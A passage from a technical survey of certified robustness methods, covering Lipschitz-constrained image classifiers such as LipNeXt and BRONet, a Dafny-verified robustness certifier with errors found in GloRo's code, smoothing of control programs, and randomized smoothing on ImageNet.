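| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | None | 99.9999%, 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80%, 721 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 80%, 252 s | 99.9999%, 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | None of 90% or more | 99.9999%, 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | None | 99.99%, 400 s |

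The logarithm accounts for most of the gain. Alone, it reached 99.9999% on four of the six tasks, though usually more slowly. The tighter constants never reached that level alone, but the planar robot needed them as well as the logarithm.

### Controllers with branches

The 2,500 tests on the unit square prove nothing about a program that may contain an unknown branch. Consider

if 0.013 < x < 0.017 and 0.013 < y < 0.017 then return −1 else return 0.1

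The coordinates of the test points are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, so every test returns 0.1. A finer grid would find this square, but any finite set of tests would miss some smaller square. Parnas saw this difficulty in testing software. A very steep network is only slightly easier to verify, since a Lipschitz constant of one million would require 25 trillion tests.

The same 2,500 tests are enough for a program with a proven Lipschitz constant of 10, which the analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues can establish for some programs. A program that jumps can also pass if its author supplies the exact location of every branch and a constant for each piece between them. Suppose a program has one branch, at x = 0.5, and a constant of 10 on each side. The line x = 0.5 follows cell edges, so every cell lies within one piece and 2,500 tests still suffice. If the branch is at x = 0.51, it cuts 50 cells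 in half, and testing both halves of each brings the total to 2,550.

A known branch can make a controller easier to verify. Suppose a controller pushes with full force, left when x is above 0.5 and right otherwise. The action is constant within each cell, so L_π is effectively 0 there. In the earlier example, this lowers K from 10 to 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, and V needs to fall by only 0.04 at each grid point instead of 0.1. The certificate argument requires V to fall at every state but does not require a continuous controller. For a long program, however, the number of pieces can double with every conditional.

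### The limit on dimension

Grid-checked certificates work reliably for two or three state variables. With four, Badings and colleagues proved probabilities of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs. A robot arm with six joints has 12 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Fifty grid points per variable would give 2.4 × 10²⁰ points, which would take about 8 million years to check at a million points per second. Refining the grid only where necessary reduces the number of points, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

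The matrix conditions of Wang and colleagues do not need a grid, but they require the controlled system to be linear, apart from uncertain parts that satisfy known inequalities. They also do not prove that the system avoids a given unsafe region.

For an image classifier with 784 inputs, the grid argument is practical only with a single test. That test certifies a radius around one image, derived from the image's margin, and leaves the rest of the input space unchecked.

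## Image classifiers built to be 1-Lipschitz, and a verified certifier

If a classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant, one evaluation of the network is enough to certify a radius around an image. Suppose the vector of all scores has constant L in Euclidean distance. When the input moves by d, this vector moves by at most Ld. Let a be the amount by which the highest score falls and b the amount by which a rival score rises. Then a² + b² is at most (Ld)², and under this limit a + b is at most √2 × Ld, which it reaches when a and b are equal. The label cannot change while a + b is smaller than the margin, so

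certified radius = margin / (√2 × L)

The rule in the first section used 2 instead of √2 because it bounded each score separately. Here L bounds how fast the whole score vector can change, so the top score and another score cannot both change by the most that either could alone.

If L = 1 and an image scores 1.3 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.354. With pixel values from 0 to 1, researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. This image is certified at the first two radii but not at the third. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps of 1/255 in one pixel value, or of one step in each of 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

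A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong, so certified robust accuracy counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified.

A large margin gives only a small certified radius if L is also large. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A classifier with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. Multiplying all scores by ten would multiply both the margin and L by ten and leave the radius unchanged, so designers usually fix L at 1 and train for a large margin.

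### Three ways to give a layer constant 1

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. In ordinary networks, the product of the layers' constants is a loose bound partly because successive layers stretch different directions. Orthogonal matrices avoid this source of looseness because they don't stretch any direction.

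One approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalise the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which are all 0 exactly when W is orthogonal. A gradient step of the right size on this penalty alone changes each stretching factor s of W to s(3 − s²)/2. Three steps take a factor of 0.8 to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. In practice, the classification loss can push W away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few such steps per update, so the factors end up near 1 but some may exceed it.

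A second approach computes each weight matrix from free parameters by a formula that can only produce orthogonal matrices. The Cayley map is an example. Its parameters form an arbitrary square matrix V, which ordinary gradient descent can change in any way. The layer computes A = V − Vᵀ and then uses the weight matrix

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Transposing A only changes its sign, so u and Au are perpendicular for every vector u. For any input x, let u = (I + A)⁻¹x. Then x = u + Au and Qx = u − Au. Since u and Au are perpendicular, both x and Qx have squared length |u|² + |Au|², so Q preserves length. The inverse exists for the same reason. If u + Au were 0, then |u|² + |Au|² would be 0, and so would u.

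For example, if A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then Q has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so Q is a rotation by about 53 degrees. After training, Q can be computed once and stored, so the layer needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

Convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, need an extra step. The Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and Trockman and Kolter applied the Cayley map to each of these matrices in 2021. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a different formula,

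W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses the part of a vector that the columns of V can produce and leaves the rest alone, so it preserves length. The matrix to invert, VᵀV, is smaller than the one in the Cayley map, which saves time. Their network is called BRONet.

The third approach leaves the network as it is and changes the optimizer. Each weight matrix starts out orthogonal, and every update multiplies it by exp(A), where A is a matrix with small entries and Aᵀ = −A that the optimizer computes from the gradient. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the weights stay orthogonal throughout training. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by a small angle.

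Computing exact exponentials is slow, so *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaces exp(A) with I + A + A²/2 when the squared entries of A add up to less than 0.05², and uses more terms for larger updates. In two dimensions, the short formula for a rotation by an angle θ stretches vectors by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8, which is less than 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁷ at this limit. These errors accumulate over many steps, so the method resets all stretching factors to 1 after each pass through the data.

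### Absolute values, sorting and skip connections

Orthogonal layers preserve the slope of a network, but ReLUs between them can still reduce it. For example, |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which a network can compute with weights 1 and −1 into the two units and weights 1 and 1 out of them. Both weight matrices have norm √2, and scaling each down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope.

No other choice of weights avoids this loss. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that if all weight matrices have norm at most 1, a ReLU network whose slope has length 1 almost everywhere must be linear. The slope is a product of matrices, none of which can lengthen a vector. An inactive unit that affects the output shortens the slope, so every such unit must be active almost everywhere, which makes the network linear. The theorem also covers the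 sigmoid and other activations that act on one number at a time and never decrease.

A 1-Lipschitz classifier certifies smaller distances when the slope of its score falls below 1. Suppose a two-class problem has its boundary at x = 0. A score of |x| certifies the full distance to the boundary, while |x|/2 certifies half of it.

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and returns the larger and the smaller of two numbers. Except for the order of the two results, this is the compare-and-swap operation that Reed and Pierce built into Fuzz so that its type checker would accept sorting programs. GroupSort only rearranges numbers, so it never reduces the slope.

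A network with MaxMin can compute |x| using two weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Layers of MaxMin joined by matrices that only reorder their inputs can also carry out Bubble Sort. Chaudhuri and colleagues needed a rule for branches and a rule for loops to prove that Bubble Sort has constant 1, but in the network this follows from each layer having constant 1.

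A skip connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, solves the problem without giving up ReLU. One such layer, called CPL, computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

When the input is a single number, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x). This equals −|x|, which has slope 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x. In general the slope is the matrix I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀDW, where D marks the active units. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of the slope matrix lie between −1 and 1.

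Anil and colleagues show that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues note that the proof measures distance by the largest coordinate change and does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result, on bounded regions, for ReLU networks with skip connections. Both results concern functions with a single output, and the question is still open for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

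### LipNeXt

LipNeXt uses only steps that preserve length or have constant 1. It represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. One block of the network does the following:

- It adds a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
- It multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
- It moves a quarter of the channels by one position, in equal parts left, right, up and down. Values that leave the grid re-enter on the opposite side.
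- It multiplies by Rᵀ, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and adds a bias.
- It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

The moving step replaces convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only move the image and perhaps flip its sign. Without the moving step, the network cannot combine information from different positions, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

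The activation is closely related to MaxMin. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a − b, a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives the maximum and minimum of a and b. Orthogonal layers can learn both rotations, so taking the absolute value of half the channels can compute the same result as MaxMin.

After the last block, the network computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions and passes the results to the classifier. The largest version has 32 blocks with 5,792 channels. Each block has two matrices, and the matrices in all the blocks together have about 2 billion parameters. Training is fast for a network this size because it only requires multiplying matrices and moving values. On one machine with eight H100 processors, a version with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, with 86 million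 parameters, took 10.5 minutes.

The table compares the two networks on CIFAR-10. In the last two rows, training also used artificial photographs from an image generator.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
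| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At about the same size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. Making LipNeXt four times larger raises its ordinary accuracy but lowers its certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. The extra images help both networks far more than the new design does. An older network, AOL, still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 without extra images (49.0%), but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

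On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a small and a large radius. LiResNet is an earlier design with constrained layers.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
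| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more than BRONet without extra images, but only 0.5 points more than BRONet with them. Hu and colleagues emphasise a gain of about 8 points at radius 1, but this is over a version of LiResNet with one fortieth as many parameters. These comparisons are therefore stronger evidence that the design scales well, which earlier ones did not, than that it performs better at a given size.

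### What the certificate costs

Ordinary networks without certificates exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as Baader and colleagues noted in their work on intervals. The best LipNeXt comes within a few percentage points of that, but certifies only 81.7% of test images at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

Some of the uncertified images are probably safe. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on a version of BRONet that had an accuracy of 81.1% on unattacked CIFAR-10 images.

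| Radius | Certified robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns, because some robust images can't be certified and an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. The gap widens from 6 points to 22 as the radius grows, because the certificate must cover the case where the margin shrinks at the maximum rate a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows, all the way to the edge of the certified region. A network's margin rarely shrinks that fast over a long distance.

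According to Brau and colleagues, adversarial training with 300 million generated images has reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They give no radius for this figure, so it cannot be compared with either column.

A certificate also applies only to the distance measure it uses. Lai and colleagues attacked a larger BRONet by changing every pixel value by up to 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 21.0%. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, far outside the certified radii. Networks trained with interval bounds reach 35.3% certified accuracy against the same changes, but their ordinary accuracy is around 50%.

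This drawback arises partly because a network with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot have large margins on all images at once. Lai and colleagues found that no margin exceeded 2.0 in their tests, however strongly training rewarded large margins. Their loss function therefore gives less weight to images that already have a comfortable margin. Replacing the usual loss with this one raised the median certified radius on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 0.258 to 0.284.

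The margin certificate also works for networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) computes a radius for each pixel and then bounds how many labels one change can alter. An input change of length ε moves the combined vector of all pixels' scores by at most Lε, and the square of that movement is the sum of the squared movements of the individual pixels' scores. The squared radii of the altered pixels can therefore add up to at most ε². If every pixel has a radius of 0.02, a change of length 0.1 can alter at most 0.1²/0.02² = 25 labels. The method takes less than a tenth of a second for an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the image.

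### A certifier proved correct in Dafny

The program that computes L, compares it with the margin and prints "certified" is ordinary software with loops and branches. Its verdict jumps from "no" to "yes" when the margin passes a threshold, so the network's continuity gives no assurance that the verdict is right. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote such a program in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification.

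Their design follows GloRo, a 2021 training method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. GloRo estimates the network's Lipschitz constant during training and adds an extra class, "not robust". This class's score is the highest rival score plus the most that an input change of length ε could narrow the gap between the predicted class and that rival. The extra class scores highest whenever the image lacks a certificate at radius ε, and training treats this as an error.

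The Dafny program first computes a bound on how fast the difference between the scores of each pair of classes i and j can change. This bound is the product of the norms of all layers except the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between rows i and j of the last weight matrix. The program then certifies a vector of scores if the top score exceeds every other score by more than ε times the bound for that pair.

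Pairwise constants can certify a much larger radius than the general formula with √2. Suppose the Lipschitz bounds of the earlier layers have a product of 1 and the last matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The difference between the rows has length 0.63, so a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.79. The whole matrix has norm 1.34, so the general formula certifies a radius of only 0.26.

Dafny checks that if the program certifies a score vector at distance ε, then for every input that the network maps to those scores, all inputs within ε receive the same label. The loop that computes a pairwise constant starts at the last layer and works backwards, and its invariant is that the current number is a valid constant for the layers processed so far. Multiplying by the norm of the preceding layer preserves the invariant. The proof assumes a few standard theorems of linear algebra, including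 the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

#### Bounding a norm from above

Most programs compute spectral norms by power iteration, the method Scaman and Virmaux used for AlexNet. It estimates the norm as the factor by which W stretches the current vector. That factor can't exceed the norm, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the most stretched direction, the method may never find the norm.

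Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration to compute an upper bound on the spectral norm of a matrix W. The program replaces W with WᵀW several times, computes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and takes a square root for each replacement. This gives an upper bound because the spectral norm of WᵀW is the square of the spectral norm of W, and the spectral norm of any matrix is at most its Frobenius norm.

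A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a true norm of 2. The table shows both methods, with power iteration starting from (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both columns converge quickly, but only the right-hand one is safe at every step. The program computes with exact fractions, but it cuts long numbers off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It finds square roots by Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2 and approaches the root from above. For x = 2, a first guess of 2 leads to 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

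#### Run times and results

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with GloRo's method and certified them on a 2021 laptop. Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes.

| Data | Hidden layers | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Time for the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 12 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
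| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The program computes the constants once for each network, then processes each score vector in about 8 milliseconds. In these tests, its certified accuracies are at most 0.22 points lower than those from GloRo's unverified code.

The larger limitation is the choice of network. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, so it can't certify networks that use convolutions or MaxMin. On CIFAR-10, at the same radius of 0.141 (36/255), LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of images without extra training images, about twice as many as the program does, but no one has verified the code behind that figure in this way.

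### Three errors in GloRo's certifier

While building their own program, Tobler and colleagues found three errors in GloRo's published code that make it certify outputs that are not robust.

The first is in power iteration, where the code rescales the vector to length 1 after each step. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. This is harmless unless the weights are very small. With a single weight of 10⁻⁵, a step multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ then leaves a length of about 0.09 instead of 1, and the next step shrinks it further. The computed norm is therefore too low, and the error grows as the weights get smaller.

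An attacker can produce such weights in any ReLU network. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the function and the true product of norms essentially unchanged. After enough repetitions, GloRo's code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that radius that altered the classifier's label for 8,682 of the certified images.

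The second error is in how the code handles ties. To find the highest rival score, the code should exclude only the top class, but it excludes every class whose score equals the top score. If all scores are equal, no rival remains and the code certifies the output at every radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, where the margin is 0 and no positive radius is safe. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for all three datasets by searching for images whose scores were all 0.

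Testing the certifier on ordinary images would almost certainly miss this error, because exact ties hardly ever occur by chance. A Dafny proof has to cover every score vector, including those with ties. Dijkstra's sensor program has the same kind of hidden special case.

The third error comes from rounding, which exact fractions avoid. When the weights are about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest that the 32-bit number format stores at full precision, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certifies every output at every radius.

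### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof treats the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The order of additions depends on the processor and the software, so a network can contain a unit whose output depends on the system it runs on. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such units to build networks that behave differently on particular systems, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this.

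Their networks are deliberate attacks, but rounding also affects networks not designed as attacks. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. As Brau and colleagues point out, whether its Lipschitz constant is really 1 therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole system, not just the certification step.

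## Gaussian smoothing of a thermostat program and of an image classifier

The certificates in the previous section depend on a Lipschitz constant that the designer builds into the network. Gaussian smoothing can produce a Lipschitz function from one that jumps. It replaces f(x) with

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + ε)

where each coordinate of the noise ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Researchers have used this operation to tune programs and to certify image classifiers.

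### Smoothing a step

The threshold program returns 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its average at x is the probability that x + ε is at least 0.5, which is

f_σ(x) = Φ((x − 0.5)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most z. This S-shaped curve is steepest at x = 0.5, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed program rises from 0.16 at x = 0.4 to 0.84 at x = 0.6, and its Lipschitz constant is about 4.

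The same limit holds for every function with values between 0 and 1, in any number of dimensions. The slope of f_σ in a given direction is

average of f(x + ε) × ε₁/σ²

where ε₁ is the part of the noise in that direction. This average is largest if f is 1 whenever ε₁ is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. Such a function is a step, so the largest possible slope is again 0.4/σ. If the outputs span a range of width R, the limit is 0.4R/σ.

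Without a bound on the outputs, a smoothed program may have no Lipschitz constant. For example, "if x > 0 then return y, else return 0" jumps from 0 to y at x = 0. Smoothing turns this jump into a slope of about 0.4y/σ, which grows without limit as y does.

Smoothing also removes isolated special cases. Dijkstra's sensor program returned 0 when the reading was exactly 17. If readings are real numbers, a noisy reading has probability 0 of being exactly 17, so this special case has no effect on the smoothed program's output.

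### Tuning a thermostat

In *Smooth Interpretation*, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama (2010) used smoothing to choose the numerical settings of control programs. Their thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than tOn and off when it is warmer than tOff. For each pair of settings, a simulation computes an error, the distance between the simulated and desired temperatures. A local search then tries nearby settings and moves to those with a smaller error.

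The thermostat's branches make this search difficult. In the simulation, each step changes a temperature T to T/2 if the heater is off and to 75 + T/2 if it is on. Suppose the room starts at 80 degrees with the heater off, and tOn is 50. The room cools to 40, the heater comes on, and the next reading is 95. Every tOff below 95 then switches the heater off and leads to the same later temperatures, so the error is constant over that range and gives no direction for the search. If tOff is 95, the heater stays on, the next reading is 122.5 instead of 47.5, and the error jumps.

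Adding noise to the settings removes the flat region. With σ = 5, a noisy tOff exceeds 95 about 16% of the time if the setting is 90 and 21% of the time if it is 91. The average error therefore changes gradually, and its slope indicates which direction is better for the search.

### Weighted Gaussians through both branches

Computing the average exactly would require running the program on every possible input. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama also rejected random sampling, because they knew of no way to guarantee that the samples would cover the runs that matter most to the average. Their interpreter instead represents the program's state as a list of normal distributions, each with a weight:

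- At a branch, it computes the probability that each distribution satisfies the guard. It then runs both branches and divides the weight between them.
- An assignment changes the mean of a distribution but not its standard deviation.
- If the list becomes too long, the interpreter merges distributions that are close together.
- It stops following a loop once the remaining runs have a weight below 10⁻⁸.

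The final output is the weighted average of the means.

One of their examples is equivalent to ReLU: "if x > 0 then leave x unchanged, else set x to 0". For an input of 0.5 and σ = 1, the test is true with probability 0.69, so the first branch gets a weight of 0.69 and a mean of 0.5, and the second gets a weight of 0.31 and a mean of 0. The interpreter returns 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.345, but the exact smoothed value is 0.70. The interpreter's result is too low because it keeps the mean of 0.5 in the first branch, while the noisy inputs that pass the test average 1.01, since the test excludes the negative ones.

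Such errors do limited harm because the smoothed program only guides the search. The search begins with a large σ, finds a minimum, and starts again from there with a smaller σ. At the end, it compares the candidates by their error in the original program.

On the thermostat, a standard local search failed with the original error but converged rapidly with the smoothed one, even though the interpreter kept at most two distributions. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama give no success rate or final settings for this experiment. They report more about a car's gearbox, where the search chooses the four speeds at which the car changes gear. The best values are 14, 24, 40 and 65. When all four speeds started at 40 or at 50, the plain search stayed on a plateau and the smoothed search found a good solution. When they all started at 30, the plain search did better, because smoothing had slightly shifted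 the minimum and these runs kept σ fixed.

A third program turns a wheel to a target angle and has 11 settings. Its error is 0 if the wheel is within 0.00001 radians of the target at the required time and 10 otherwise, so almost every combination of settings lies on a plateau. The plain search found no useful combination, but the smoothed search found settings that bring the wheel to the target on time.

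### An interpreter with guarantees

Merging distributions can make the smoothed program's output jump again, because a small change in the input can change which distributions the interpreter merges. For the wheel, a limit of 30 distributions caused large jumps, which almost disappeared with a limit of 150.

*Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly* (Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, 2011) describes an interpreter that avoids this problem. Exact smoothing is undecidable for arbitrary programs, so the interpreter first finds two simpler programs, one whose output is never above the original's and one whose output is never below it. Each is a sum of pieces that are linear on a box of inputs and 0 elsewhere, and a formula gives the exact smoothed value of such a piece. Averaging preserves order, so the smoothed value of the original lies between those of the two simpler programs.

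The interpreter is sound because the interval it returns always contains the smoothed program's value, though the original program's value may lie outside it. For example, at x = 0.6 with σ = 0.1, an interval from 0.83 to 0.85 is sound for the threshold program, even though the program itself returns 1.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama also prove that the slope of the result grows at most linearly with the input and σ, as long as σ stays above some fixed positive number. They conclude that the slope has a Lipschitz constant, but this does not follow. In the smoothed version of "if x > 0 then return y, else return 0", the rate at which the slope changes near x = 0 grows with y. The paper contains no experiments.

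### Slopes across branches

Neural network training uses automatic differentiation, which computes slopes from the arithmetic a program performs. For the threshold program, this method gives a slope of 0 everywhere except at the jump. Averaging these zeros over noisy inputs still gives 0, even though the smoothed program has a slope of up to 0.4/σ.

Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023), in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches*, compute the gradients of smoothed C++ programs either by differentiating the weighted Gaussians, whose weights change with the input, or by combining automatic differentiation with random sampling. They tested both methods on four problems with jumps. The success of the first method depended on how complex the branching was. The sampling method was competitive on all four problems and converged substantially faster than the alternatives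 on the one with the most dimensions. Sampling therefore worked better in practice than Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama had expected.

*DeGAS* (Randone, Doz and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling for programs that draw random numbers and have no loops. After a branch, it gives each distribution the mean and spread of the values that passed the test. In the ReLU example, this changes the first branch's mean from 0.5 to 1.01 and gives the correct result, 0.70.

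DeGAS adds a little noise when a program sets a variable to a constant or to a linear function of other variables, as in y := 0 or y := x + 1. After y := 0, the noise would give the condition "y equals 0" a probability of 0, so the method replaces it with "y is close to 0". As the noise shrinks, the results approach those of the method without noise. On 13 benchmark programs, its accuracy and running time were competitive with standard methods, including sampling. DeGAS also solved some problems on which the sampling methods failed to converge because the programs test continuous variables.

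### A vote over noisy images

Randomized smoothing applies the same averaging to a classifier's labels. It makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved robustness for such a vote, using results from differential privacy, the standard for which Reed and Pierce designed Fuzz. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius around the image within which the vote shares guarantee that the label stays the same.

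Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label of the smoothed classifier is the same for every change to the image of Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, then R = 0.42. Vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give R = 1.16.

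The proof for two classes looks for the worst possible base classifier. Of all classifiers that label 80% of the noisy copies "cat", the one that loses the most votes when the image moves has a straight boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a movement of length d, its share for "cat" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − d/σ)

With σ = 0.5, this share is 0.60 at d = 0.3 and falls to 0.5 at d = 0.42. Every other classifier with the same initial share keeps at least as many votes.

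The general slope limit of 0.4/σ would give a certified radius of only 0.38 in this example, and 0.61 for a vote share of 0.99. The exact formula gives a larger radius because a vote share close to 1 can only change slowly.

The formula does not depend on the base classifier's Lipschitz constant. The noise limits how fast the vote shares can change, even if the classifier is a deep network with a product bound of 10²⁷ or a program with many jumps. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

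For a classifier with a straight boundary, such as the threshold program, the vote gives the same labels as the original classifier, and the radius R equals the distance to the boundary. At x = 0.7 with σ = 0.1, 97.7% of the noisy inputs are above 0.5, so R = 0.2, the distance to the threshold. The smoothed classifier's label still jumps at 0.5, because only the vote shares are continuous.

### Sampling the vote

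The exact vote shares of a neural network are too hard to compute, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to choose the label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to 1 − p_A. If the lower limit is not above one half, the program abstains.

The guarantee is probabilistic because, for each image, the sampling has up to a 0.1% chance of producing a radius that is too large. Certifying 50,000 images could therefore produce up to 50 false certificates on average.

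The number of samples also limits the radius. The table shows the largest possible radius at 99.9% confidence if every noisy copy gets the same label.

| Samples | Lower limit on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 photographs. Predicting a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but the program abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving an image to a point where two labels get almost equal votes.

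### Results on ImageNet

An ordinary classifier performs badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The denoised image can differ from the original in ways that confuse the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for noise that causes especially damaging errors and trains the classifier on the results.

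| Method | Samples per image | Certified at 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser with fine-tuned classifier, 2022 | 10,000 | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
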